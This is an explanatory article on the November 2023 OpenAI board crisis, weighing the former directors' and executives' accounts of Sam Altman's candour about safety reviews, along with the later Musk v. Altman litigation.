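# Insider accounts of the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and what they show about how its leaders treated safety

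## The board, the dismissal and the record that followed

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and nine others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been candid with them. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him had lost their seats.

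The directors gave no examples at the time. Most of what the public knows came out over the next two and a half years, from former directors, executives, journalists and lawyers, and finally from witnesses under oath. Many of them had a stake in the story. Some of their accounts concern whether Altman told the truth about safety reviews, so these accounts of one man's conduct are also evidence about how OpenAI's leaders treated their safety commitments in private.

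### A nonprofit in charge of a company

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit arm to raise money and attract researchers, according to WMOT's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). They created one in 2019 and put it under the nonprofit's control.

In 2023, OpenAI's board of directors headed OpenAI, Inc., a charity under US tax law. The charity controlled the operating business, OpenAI Global, LLC, through a company that it owned, so the board had the final say over the business. Employees and outside investors held most of the business through a holding company, and Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, held a minority stake. The business was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that its investors could earn returns only up to a limit.

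Directors of an ordinary company answer to its shareholders. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission. In its announcement of Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) described advancing the mission as the board's "fundamental governance responsibility", and pointed out that most directors were independent and that the independent ones held no equity. On paper, then, the board could stop a profitable product, or destroy much of the value of the investors' shares, if it judged that the mission required it. (This structure no longer exists in the same form. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, in which the nonprofit took a 26 percent stake.)

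Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three were co-founders who worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to dismiss Altman.

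Four votes were enough only because Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier in 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. A majority of nine would have required five votes. The bylaws let a majority remove any director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting.

The design had two weaknesses. The independent directors did not work at the company, so they depended on its managers, above all Altman, to tell them what was happening there. A board in that position cannot easily check whether what it hears is true, and if it stops believing its chief executive, it can do little short of replacing him. The business also depended on Microsoft's money and on several hundred employees who could take jobs elsewhere. Neither Microsoft nor the staff had a vote on the board, but either could badly damage the company by leaving.

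### The Deployment Safety Board

The later accounts repeatedly mention the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a group inside OpenAI that reviewed individual models and features for safety before release. It was separate from the board of directors, which oversaw the company as a whole. A director who wanted to know whether a new feature had passed a safety review would have had to ask someone in management or ask to see the paperwork.

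Neither OpenAI's November 2023 announcement of the dismissal nor its later summary of the outside investigation mentions the DSB, so these official statements don't show who its members were or whether it could block a launch or only advise on one. The seriousness of a missed review depends partly on that authority. If the DSB had to approve every release, then releasing a feature without its approval broke a rule, but if managers could decide which releases needed a review, the same event might be a judgment call, perhaps a poor one. Whether somebody then described the event accurately to the directors is a separate question in either case.

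No US law in 2023 required a company to hold such reviews, but OpenAI had promised to hold them through the DSB. Toner later said that the company had only a small number of formal safety processes. With so few, a false report about one of them would have left the directors with little other information about safety at the company.

### Five days in November 2023

Around noon in San Francisco on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman over a video call that they were removing him. He had a few minutes' notice. Sutskever told Brockman within half an hour, and OpenAI announced the removal publicly about half an hour after that. OpenAI said that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. The announcement cited no incident, document or product. It named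 Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

The plan began to fail the same day. The directors had announced that Brockman would give up the chairmanship but keep his job. The news site TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* reported that he resigned that afternoon. Three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned too.

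Over the weekend investors pressed for Altman's return. The press reported on Saturday that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, mediated. Murati, whom the board had chosen two days earlier to replace Altman, wanted to rehire them both. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former chief executive of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days.

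On Monday Microsoft offered Altman, Brockman and several colleagues a new AI research team of their own. The same day 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal three days before, but he signed the letter and publicly apologised for his role.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November, the date OpenAI gives for the decision to rehire Altman, though some chronologies put his return on the 22nd. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, who became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct.

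The directors had the votes they needed throughout, but they had no response when the workforce was ready to leave for the company's largest backer. By then, they had given the public one sentence of explanation.

### How the accounts came out

The fuller explanations arrived in stages, and they differ in who was speaking and under what conditions.

- November 2023: the announcement of the dismissal. It is the only public account that the directors gave as a board, and it dates from the day itself. It makes a general charge and stops there.
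- March 2024: a summary of the WilmerHale review. A special committee of the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to look into the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and went through more than 30,000 documents. The company's summary put the dismissal down to a loss of trust and not to worries about product safety. On the day the summary came out, the board gave Altman his seat back and added three new directors.
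- May 2024: an interview and an article. Toner explained the board's reasons in some detail on a podcast, and she and McCauley published an article together. Both were now private citizens making their case in public, with no oath and no cross-examination.
- 2025: books. Journalists who had interviewed people in and around the company published narrative histories of it, with new scenes and new particulars. A good deal of this is secondhand, meaning that the person describing an event had learned of it from somebody else.
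- October 2025: Sutskever's deposition. In a deposition lawyers question a witness under oath before trial, and they can use the recording in court. Much of the questioning concerned the Sutskever memo, a 52-page document about Altman that Sutskever had sent to the independent directors in autumn 2023. He had written a separate memo about Brockman.
- January 2026: unsealed court documents. These let outsiders read evidence that until then only the parties and the judge had seen.
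- April and May 2026: the trial of *Musk v. Altman*. Jurors heard Altman, Brockman and Nadella, and they also heard Toner and McCauley on the decision to dismiss Altman, as reported in AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

A witness who testified in 2026 had had years to read other accounts of the crisis, so a detail that appears in both a book and later testimony may come from a single source. Messages and memos from 2023 predate those accounts, though their writers may have had a motive to slant them.

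The deposition, the unsealed documents and the trial testimony all came from a single lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who had left OpenAI's board more than five years before the dismissal.

### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. He wanted control of the organisation, the other founders refused, and in 2018 he left the board. In 2023 he started a rival company, xAI. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, and sued them again that August in the federal court that eventually heard the case.

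Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a particular charitable purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had broken it by turning OpenAI into a commercial business and enriching themselves. He wanted the defendants to pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit structure undone. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the donations had come without conditions, that Musk had himself supported a for-profit subsidiary, and that he was suing to hurt a competitor.

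Musk's case shrank before it reached a jury. In an April 2026 filing, OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims in his original complaint, of which four remained for trial against the company and its executives. Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* that Musk abandoned the two fraud claims days before the trial began. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, plus a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had already dismissed the claims Musk tried to bring on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing.

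Altman's dismissal came up at trial because it bore on his credibility, though none of the surviving claims required jurors to decide whether he had misled his board in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Musk's lawyers repeatedly cited the dismissal to argue that even OpenAI's own directors had not trusted Altman. In his closing argument, Steven Molo, Musk's lead lawyer, told jurors that if they did not believe Altman, the defendants could not win. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, answered that every other important witness had backed up Altman and nobody had backed up Musk.

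The record is uneven partly because each side chose its questions to make one man look honest or dishonest, and neither needed a complete history of OpenAI's safety reviews. The judge also limited testimony about the larger subject of AI risk. She would not let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher whom Musk's side had called as an expert, tell jurors about the possibility of human extinction, because she thought it would prejudice them. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* describes that ruling in its account of the trial, which included 11 days of live testimony and more than 20 witnesses.

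On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) reproduced, shows that the jurors answered only the questions about the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing, and did not decide whether anyone had breached a charitable trust.

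No court has ruled on whose account of the dismissal is true. The reasoning behind the verdict has little to do with the dismissal. Musk had three years to sue and did so in 2024, so the jurors had to decide what he knew, or should have known, by some point in 2021, two years before the board acted. Even a verdict on the merits would have decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a donor's purpose, leaving readers to infer what the jurors made of Toner's or Altman's evidence. OpenAI can fairly say that it won, but neither it nor Musk's supporters can cite the outcome as a finding on whether Altman was candid with his directors.

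The testimony and exhibits remain public whatever happens to the claims. James Rubinowitz, a New York lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation, told Local News Matters that OpenAI had won but left damaging evidence about its governance permanently on the record.

Within hours, Musk promised to appeal. He called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would go to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. A party in a US federal court can ordinarily appeal only after the trial judge has resolved every claim, and most of Musk's had not yet come to trial. Molo said he would ask for permission to appeal without waiting for the rest. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers suggested an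 appeal would be difficult in any case, because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

On 1 July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator for Musk's antitrust claims and for everything else in the case without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Nine days later, in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, Swift and Wilts (2026) wrote that a new order might get the antitrust claims a hearing, but doubted that the claims would make much progress before this judge. None of this coverage, which runs to 10 July 2026, reports that Musk had filed his appeal. If he files and wins, the most likely result is a new trial on the charitable-trust claims, with Altman's dismissal again serving as background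 evidence about his credibility.

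## The former directors' account: a board that could not trust what it was told

Musk's lawyers drew much of their attack on Altman's credibility from Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who dismissed him. Since 2024 both have said they voted to remove him because they could no longer believe what he told them. They consider that a safety problem whether or not OpenAI had released anything dangerous.

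### Why candour mattered for safety

The directors start from the premise that the board depends on managers for information. Outside directors can recognize a weak safety process and ask for a better one only if the chief executive reports accurately. If he doesn't, the public can't infer anything from the directors' lack of objections.

McCauley described this dependence in her deposition, which jurors watched on 7 May 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she had joined the board in November 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she thought could resist investor pressure. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. She came to doubt that the board had meaningful oversight of the business, just when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

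On the same day, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as an expert for Musk's side, which was paying him $1,500 an hour. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion rested on assumed facts, so it is not evidence that the events happened. But the principle is easy to defend, because the next model may not be safe and the directors will be relying on the same person to tell them about it.

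Toner has rejected speculation that a technical advance frightened the board. The directors' case depends instead on whether Altman's statements or silences misled them, and whether the matters involved were important enough that a board should have known the truth. Most of the dispute is about those two questions.

The directors' duty to the mission also helps explain why warnings of OpenAI's collapse did not persuade Toner to back down. According to Fortune (2023), Toner said a lawyer told her that she would breach her fiduciary duties, her legal obligations to the organisation, unless she resigned immediately. She maintained that even the company's destruction might "align with the mission". Sutskever remembered her saying something similar, more bluntly, to OpenAI's executives after the dismissal. He testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but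 that in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

### Toner's interview

In May 2024 Toner gave her first long interview since the end of the WilmerHale review, on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes her as saying that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board". She gave several examples and said there were others she couldn't share.

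Altman replied the next day that he "respectfully, but very significantly" disagreed with her recollection. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical claim-by-claim check posted online soon after the interview, includes his reply. It gives a good idea of how little outsiders could confirm in 2024. Some of its verdicts now need revising, because Toner and McCauley have since testified under oath.

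### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner says that nobody told the board beforehand and that "we learned about ChatGPT on Twitter". If she were wrong, Altman could have disproved her claim with one email, but he has instead explained why the launch seemed minor at the time.

He said that OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, and that GPT-3.5, the model behind it, had been available for about eight months. He also said he had "talked a lot with our board about a release plan" that the company was moving towards. He did not say that he had told the directors about ChatGPT itself.

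The evidence about how popular OpenAI's staff expected ChatGPT to be favours Altman. *The Atlantic* reported that many employees, including some who worked on safety, didn't realise it had launched, and that the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week. The directors had also seen a demonstration of GPT-4, a stronger model, that summer, according to excerpts from Toner's deposition in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). So Altman was not hiding the underlying technology from them.

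*An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* concludes that Toner's claim is true but not clearly a big deal, since nobody has shown that Altman broke a rule or expectation that the board had set. That is a fair judgment on misconduct, but it does less to answer the directors' worry about oversight. By his own account, Altman misjudged how much ChatGPT would matter, and a board that hears only about the products its chief executive considers important will not hear about the ones he underestimates.

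Toner's later testimony makes the episode less dramatic. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported from the courtroom that she had seen screenshots of ChatGPT on Twitter and wasn't surprised that nobody had told her. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said. She took this as a sign that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role". Her reaction fits her claim of a long-running pattern, but it also raises the question of what the directors did about it, since ChatGPT came out almost a year before they dismissed Altman.

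Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board at the time, testified that the "entire board had voiced extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication to the directors, and that this was the first concern she raised internally about Altman. If she is right, Altman knew from then on that the directors expected to be told about such things, and any later omissions look worse than this one. But Zilis is not a neutral witness. She has children with Musk, his side called her to testify, and his lawyers represented her. Robertson and colleagues also noted that her answers on the stand often differed slightly from those in her deposition.

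### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young technology companies. In the interview, Toner said that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund, although he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

According to her deposition, founders and investors at a dinner asked D'Angelo about the fund's structure and possible conflicts with OpenAI's own investors. He emailed the board for an explanation, and in the exchange that followed the directors learned that Altman owned the fund. They had first worried about fairness, because OpenAI was contributing engineering expertise and time to the fund's companies and OpenAI's investors might see none of the benefit. Then they also began to worry that Altman had not told them he was the owner.

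OpenAI agrees that Altman owned the fund. It said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always intended the arrangement to be temporary. In April it announced that he was no longer the owner. It denied that he had any personal investment or financial interest in the fund. At the trial Altman testified that he had never received money from it, as Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in the same live coverage of the trial. He said he had "temporarily held the gp position" because he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and giving the role to anyone else would have had bad tax consequences. (The GP, or general partner, runs an investment fund and usually takes a share of its profits.)

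These answers deal with whether Altman profited, while Toner's main complaint is that he kept quiet. Both sides could be right, because the directors might still have expected to hear that their chief executive owned a fund with the company's name on it, even if the arrangement was temporary, convenient for tax and worth nothing to him. But Toner went further in her deposition, saying that Altman had "a financial stake in the fund", which OpenAI denies. The fund's legal papers would show whether he had a right to any profits, but the public argument has rested on each side's word.

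Her claim about his supposed independence is harder to check. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* describes a search for public statements in which Altman denied any financial interest in OpenAI. The search found only the narrower statement that he had no equity, which he made in interviews and to a Senate committee. Toner may have had in mind what he said to the board in private. At the trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Molo, attacked the Senate answer because Altman had an indirect interest through another company. Altman told the jury that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). He was answering questions about companies he had invested in, so it isn't clear that he meant to include the Startup Fund.

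The fund matters to the directors' case because it is evidence of whether Altman volunteered information his board would obviously want, though it has little to do with safety.

### The formal safety processes

Of Toner's accusations, the most serious for safety was also the vaguest. She said that "on multiple occasions" Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's "small number of formal safety processes". As a result, she said, the directors could hardly know how well those processes were working or what might need to change.

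Toner named no process, model or date in the interview. She also said "inaccurate" here, though elsewhere she spoke of lying, and a chief executive can pass on a mistaken report in good faith. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* said the claim could be a big deal but found no details and no support beyond testimony, which was the right verdict in 2024. Altman's general disagreement with her recollection was no more specific than her claim.

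McCauley gave the details under oath. She agreed in her deposition that three incidents involving safety reviews of GPT-4 and its later versions had contributed to the dismissal, and said the directors had seen screenshots relating to one of them. Her answers are specific enough to check against other testimony and documents.

In her deposition, Toner compared making AI models to alchemy rather than chemistry, since nobody has a clear-cut way to test them for safety, and described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time. So even from an accurate report, the directors would have learned only that a model had passed a rather improvised review. But they would have struggled to press for better reviews if they were misinformed about the existing ones.

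### Disputes over who sat on the board

Toner also described several episodes in which she thought Altman tried to shape the board that was meant to supervise him. Her accounts of these episodes come from the deposition excerpts that Heath published.

In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo should probably step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, makes Poe, a product that uses language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. The directors had already discussed conflicts in detail and decided that a director could not be closely involved with a company that trained its own frontier models, which Quora did not do. When Toner pointed this out, Brockman gave a different reason. He said that D'Angelo being both a customer and a director was making communication difficult inside the company.

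Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about that before anyone removed D'Angelo from the board. She later learned that Altman had either not had the conversation or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" to remove D'Angelo because he had become a more active director after seeing GPT-4. The change of reasons gives some support to her inference about their motives, but a director who is also a customer can cause real friction.

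Later in 2023 the board discussed expanding, and OpenAI considered four AI safety experts: Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra. Toner accepted a lawyer's description of Altman as "dragging his feet" and said that he had contributed significantly to a deadlock over adding a safety expert. The deadlock kept the board at six members. The candidates Altman put forward generally came from commercial startups. This looks more like a disagreement about priorities than dishonesty, because a chief executive may sincerely believe that his board needs more business experience.

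Altman also suggested making a personal campaign contribution of several hundred thousand dollars to Will Hurd, a politician he expected to rejoin the board. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told him that it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. Toner took the proposal as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence". But in this case Altman raised the idea with the directors and gave way when they objected, which is roughly how oversight should work.

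### *Decoding Intentions* and the attempt to remove Toner

In October 2023 Toner's employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper she had written with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. It examines how outsiders can judge whether a government or company means what it says about AI, a problem similar to the board's own.

The paper proposes looking for costly signals, which CSET defines as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to keep its word. For example, a public commitment to test models ties the sender's hands, and large investments in testing facilities are a sunk cost. The paper also discusses instalment costs, which the sender pays later, and reducible costs, which the sender pays at the start but can offset over time.

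One of the paper's three case studies concerns companies that develop large language models. It praises Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot, Claude, until another company had put out a similarly capable product, and says Anthropic showed its willingness to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release "appeared to spur". The passage criticises the effect of OpenAI's launch on the industry but doesn't accuse OpenAI of releasing an unsafe model. Even so, an OpenAI director had co-written a paper that presented a competitor as more restrained.

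Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly, according to a December 2023 *Wall Street Journal* report, and he then approached other directors about removing her. He was entitled to do that, but Toner objects to how he did it. She said in the interview that he "started lying to other board members" to push her out.

The alleged lie was that McCauley wanted Toner off the board. People with knowledge of the conversations told *The New York Times* that Altman had said this, and that McCauley called it "absolutely false" when other directors asked her. The *Journal*'s sources said, more mildly, that he had left a misleading perception. Field and Lopatto (2026) report in the live coverage that Toner said in her deposition that Altman made the claim to Sutskever.

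Removing a director took four of the six votes. If Brockman and Sutskever had sided with Altman, they would have had three votes and needed either McCauley's or D'Angelo's. McCauley's supposed opinion could therefore have decided the matter, and if Sutskever believed that she already favoured removal, he might have thought the question nearly settled.

In 2024 *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* treated this charge as unproven, partly because Toner was the only named person who had made it. Since then McCauley has confirmed under oath that Altman misrepresented her as saying that Toner should leave. Her testimony adds substantially to the evidence, because nobody is better placed to say what she thought. But she did not hear Altman's conversation with Sutskever, and she can't rule out that Altman had honestly misread her. Sutskever might have settled the point, but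 he said in his deposition that he didn't remember the specifics of his discussion with Altman about Toner's possible departure.

Sutskever did remember disliking the paper. He called it a "strange" thing for Toner to have done and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director of OpenAI, though he recalled its praise for Anthropic rather than its criticism of OpenAI. He also testified that he had at one point expressed support for removing her or asking her to leave. So Altman was not alone in objecting, and he had at least some grounds to think the board might agree with him. It is unknown whether Sutskever expressed that support before or after hearing about McCauley's supposed view. Within weeks, he voted with Toner and McCauley to dismiss Altman.

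Toner thinks the press has made too much of the paper. She said Altman tried to remove her from the board in late October 2023, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously about whether we needed to fire him". If that timing is right, the quarrel did not start the discussions that led to his dismissal, but Toner was then judging a man who was trying to get rid of her.

### The *Economist* article

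Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist*, also in May 2024, that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. Their experience there had convinced them that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner).

If OpenAI's unusual structure was not enough, a company with an ordinary one should be expected to do worse. This reasoning is sensible, but it generalises from one company, and most of the incidents that the two women describe concern one man's honesty. Those incidents do not by themselves show that he was pursuing profit. ChatGPT is a poor example of that motive, because OpenAI expected little from it. The five days after the dismissal support the article better, because investors and employees with a great deal of money at stake overcame directors who had the legal power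 to act.

The two also complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify the WilmerHale review's conclusions and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. Taylor and Summers, two of the new directors, answered them in the same magazine.

### What the directors said under oath

Lawyers had recorded both women's depositions in 2025, and jurors saw parts of them on 6 and 7 May 2026. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her with his concerns about Altman. She said the directors called the problem "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that she said the pattern related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

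Toner's wording matters because summaries of the crisis tend to pick out one cause. Field and Lopatto, for instance, summarised that part of the testimony as saying that the directors removed Altman primarily over the Startup Fund. Toner's own words contradict this. In an exchange from her deposition, McCauley confirmed six incidents, and the fund was not among them. They were the three safety reviews, the stalled search for a safety expert, the ChatGPT launch and the false report of McCauley's view on Toner. The lawyer chose and worded the items, and McCauley mostly answered yes, so the list shows what she accepted as reasons but not how she would have ranked them.

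Toner said that Altman could always produce an innocuous explanation for any single incident, which makes it appealing to argue from the pattern instead. After enough incidents, a reasonable director might stop believing the explanations. But people who have already lost trust in someone may start to read his ambiguous acts in the worst light. The ChatGPT launch and the attempt to remove D'Angelo came well before the autumn of 2023, so the directors did not build the whole pattern out of events from the weeks when they were deciding to dismiss Altman, though they may have reinterpreted the older events during those weeks.

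McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns": resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had brought to the board. She described repeated crises "stemming from Sam's behavior". Her broadest charge was that other people at OpenAI had begun copying Altman's dishonesty, which had produced "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". If she was right, the directors could not have solved their problem by asking other managers instead of Altman. But McCauley did not work at the company, and The Mendocino Voice describes her as saying that the board was hearing about a toxic culture, so her account of life inside OpenAI is at least partly secondhand.

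Altman testified the following week. When Molo listed the former colleagues and directors who had testified that he lied to or misled them, Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice. He also told the jury that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

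A misunderstanding could plausibly explain the dispute over the ChatGPT launch, and perhaps the one over the Startup Fund, where the complaint is mainly that Altman left something out. It is a less plausible explanation for the attempt to remove Toner, because Altman would have had to be mistaken about whether McCauley wanted a fellow director removed.

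## The executives' account: Sutskever's memo and Murati's evidence

In the autumn of 2023, the independent directors learned a great deal about Altman from Sutskever, the chief scientist and a fellow director, and Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner testified that what the two executives told the directors materially advanced the board's own concerns (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Within days of Altman's dismissal, both executives were helping to bring him back.

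### The memo

Musk's lawyers deposed Sutskever in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. He testified that he had told the independent directors what he thought of Altman, and that they seemed concerned and asked whether he had screenshots to support it. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request. He wrote the 52-page memo in response.

Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. One section, "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review. Another, "Pitting People Against Each Other", covered Altman's earlier dealings with Dario and Daniela Amodei, the siblings who left OpenAI in 2020 and went on to run Anthropic. Other sections dealt with Altman's treatment of Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, and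 with what the memo called "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". Only the DSB section concerns a safety process, while the others describe how difficult senior staff found it to work with Altman.

Sutskever answered "Termination" when asked what action he had thought appropriate. He sent the memo only to the independent directors because he was discussing the matter only with them. He did not send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". For much the same reason, he used a form of email that deletes itself. He was worried about a leak, but when Musk's lawyer pressed him on what harm it would do, he described only "a generalized concern".

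If the memo's main charge was true, the secrecy made sense, because a chief executive who told each person what they wanted to hear might well have won over the directors one at a time. But the secrecy also kept Altman from answering the memo before the vote, and he knew more about most of the episodes than anyone else did.

Press reports disagree about the memo's length, some giving 52 pages and others about seventy. Sutskever accepted the lower figure under oath, and the page numbers lawyers read out are consistent with it. They called page 529 of the court's copy the second page and cited nothing beyond page 570, while a 52-page document would end at page 579. The higher figure probably includes other papers. It may include Sutskever's memo about Brockman, which he also sent to the board and which would then be about 18 pages long. The figure could also come from a larger collection. Semafor's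 *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), which summarises the April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, mentions memos by Dario Amodei alongside Sutskever's. According to that summary, some directors took the documents as proof that they could not trust Altman with a role on which humanity's future might depend.

At the deposition, Sutskever said that his lawyers had a copy of the Brockman memo, and Musk's lawyers complained that they had not received it. Calcalist reported that a magistrate judge, Thomas Hixson, gave Sutskever until 5 November 2025 to produce it. According to MLex (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order and wrote that OpenAI's board had reviewed the memo before dismissing Altman. The directors therefore had two documents from Sutskever when they voted, though the public argument has been almost entirely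 about the one on Altman.

### Where the evidence came from

Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. They included text messages between Altman and Brockman, and Murati's own written review of Altman. He thought she had probably seen the finished memo, though he did not definitely remember showing it to her. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before it went to the directors.

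Some of this was good evidence. A screenshot of a text exchange shows what people wrote at the time, so a reader has to trust Murati only about what she left out. Sutskever also knew some episodes first-hand. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. In the quarrel with Dario Amodei, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, Sutskever thought Amodei's conditions were unfair, but he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

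Other items were much weaker, and the claim about Y Combinator shows how they got into the memo. Altman ran Y Combinator, a company that funds and coaches start-ups, before he ran OpenAI. On the memo's second page, Sutskever wrote that Altman had been "pushed out from YC for similar behaviors", such as creating chaos and setting people against each other. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked how he knew, he said Murati had told him about a conversation she had had with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never spoke to Lightcap about it.

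The story had passed through at least two people before the directors read it, and Lightcap may himself have heard it from someone else. This mattered more because the story came near the front of the memo, and directors who believed that Altman had already lost one job over such behaviour would find the rest easier to believe. Yet the claim was also one of the easiest to check, since anyone who had been in charge at Y Combinator when Altman left could have confirmed or denied it.

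Sutskever also included a claim from Murati about Brockman's departure from the payments company Stripe without asking Brockman about it. He did not speak to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion was at issue in the section on the DSB, or to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings described in the section on retaliation. When Eddy asked why not, Sutskever said it had not occurred to him. He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

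In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors talk to certain people, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had done so, and he had never discussed it with the other directors. Toner's testimony shows that the directors at least had their own conversations with Murati, the main source, before the vote.

Eddy had an obvious interest in making the memo look like gossip, and Sutskever's failure to question people doesn't make its claims false. Murati has since confirmed several of them under oath, testifying that Altman undermined her, pitted executives against one another and was "not always" candid with her (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Sutskever's failure to check those claims matters less now that the person with firsthand knowledge has testified. She can't confirm the Y Combinator story, which she was only passing on.

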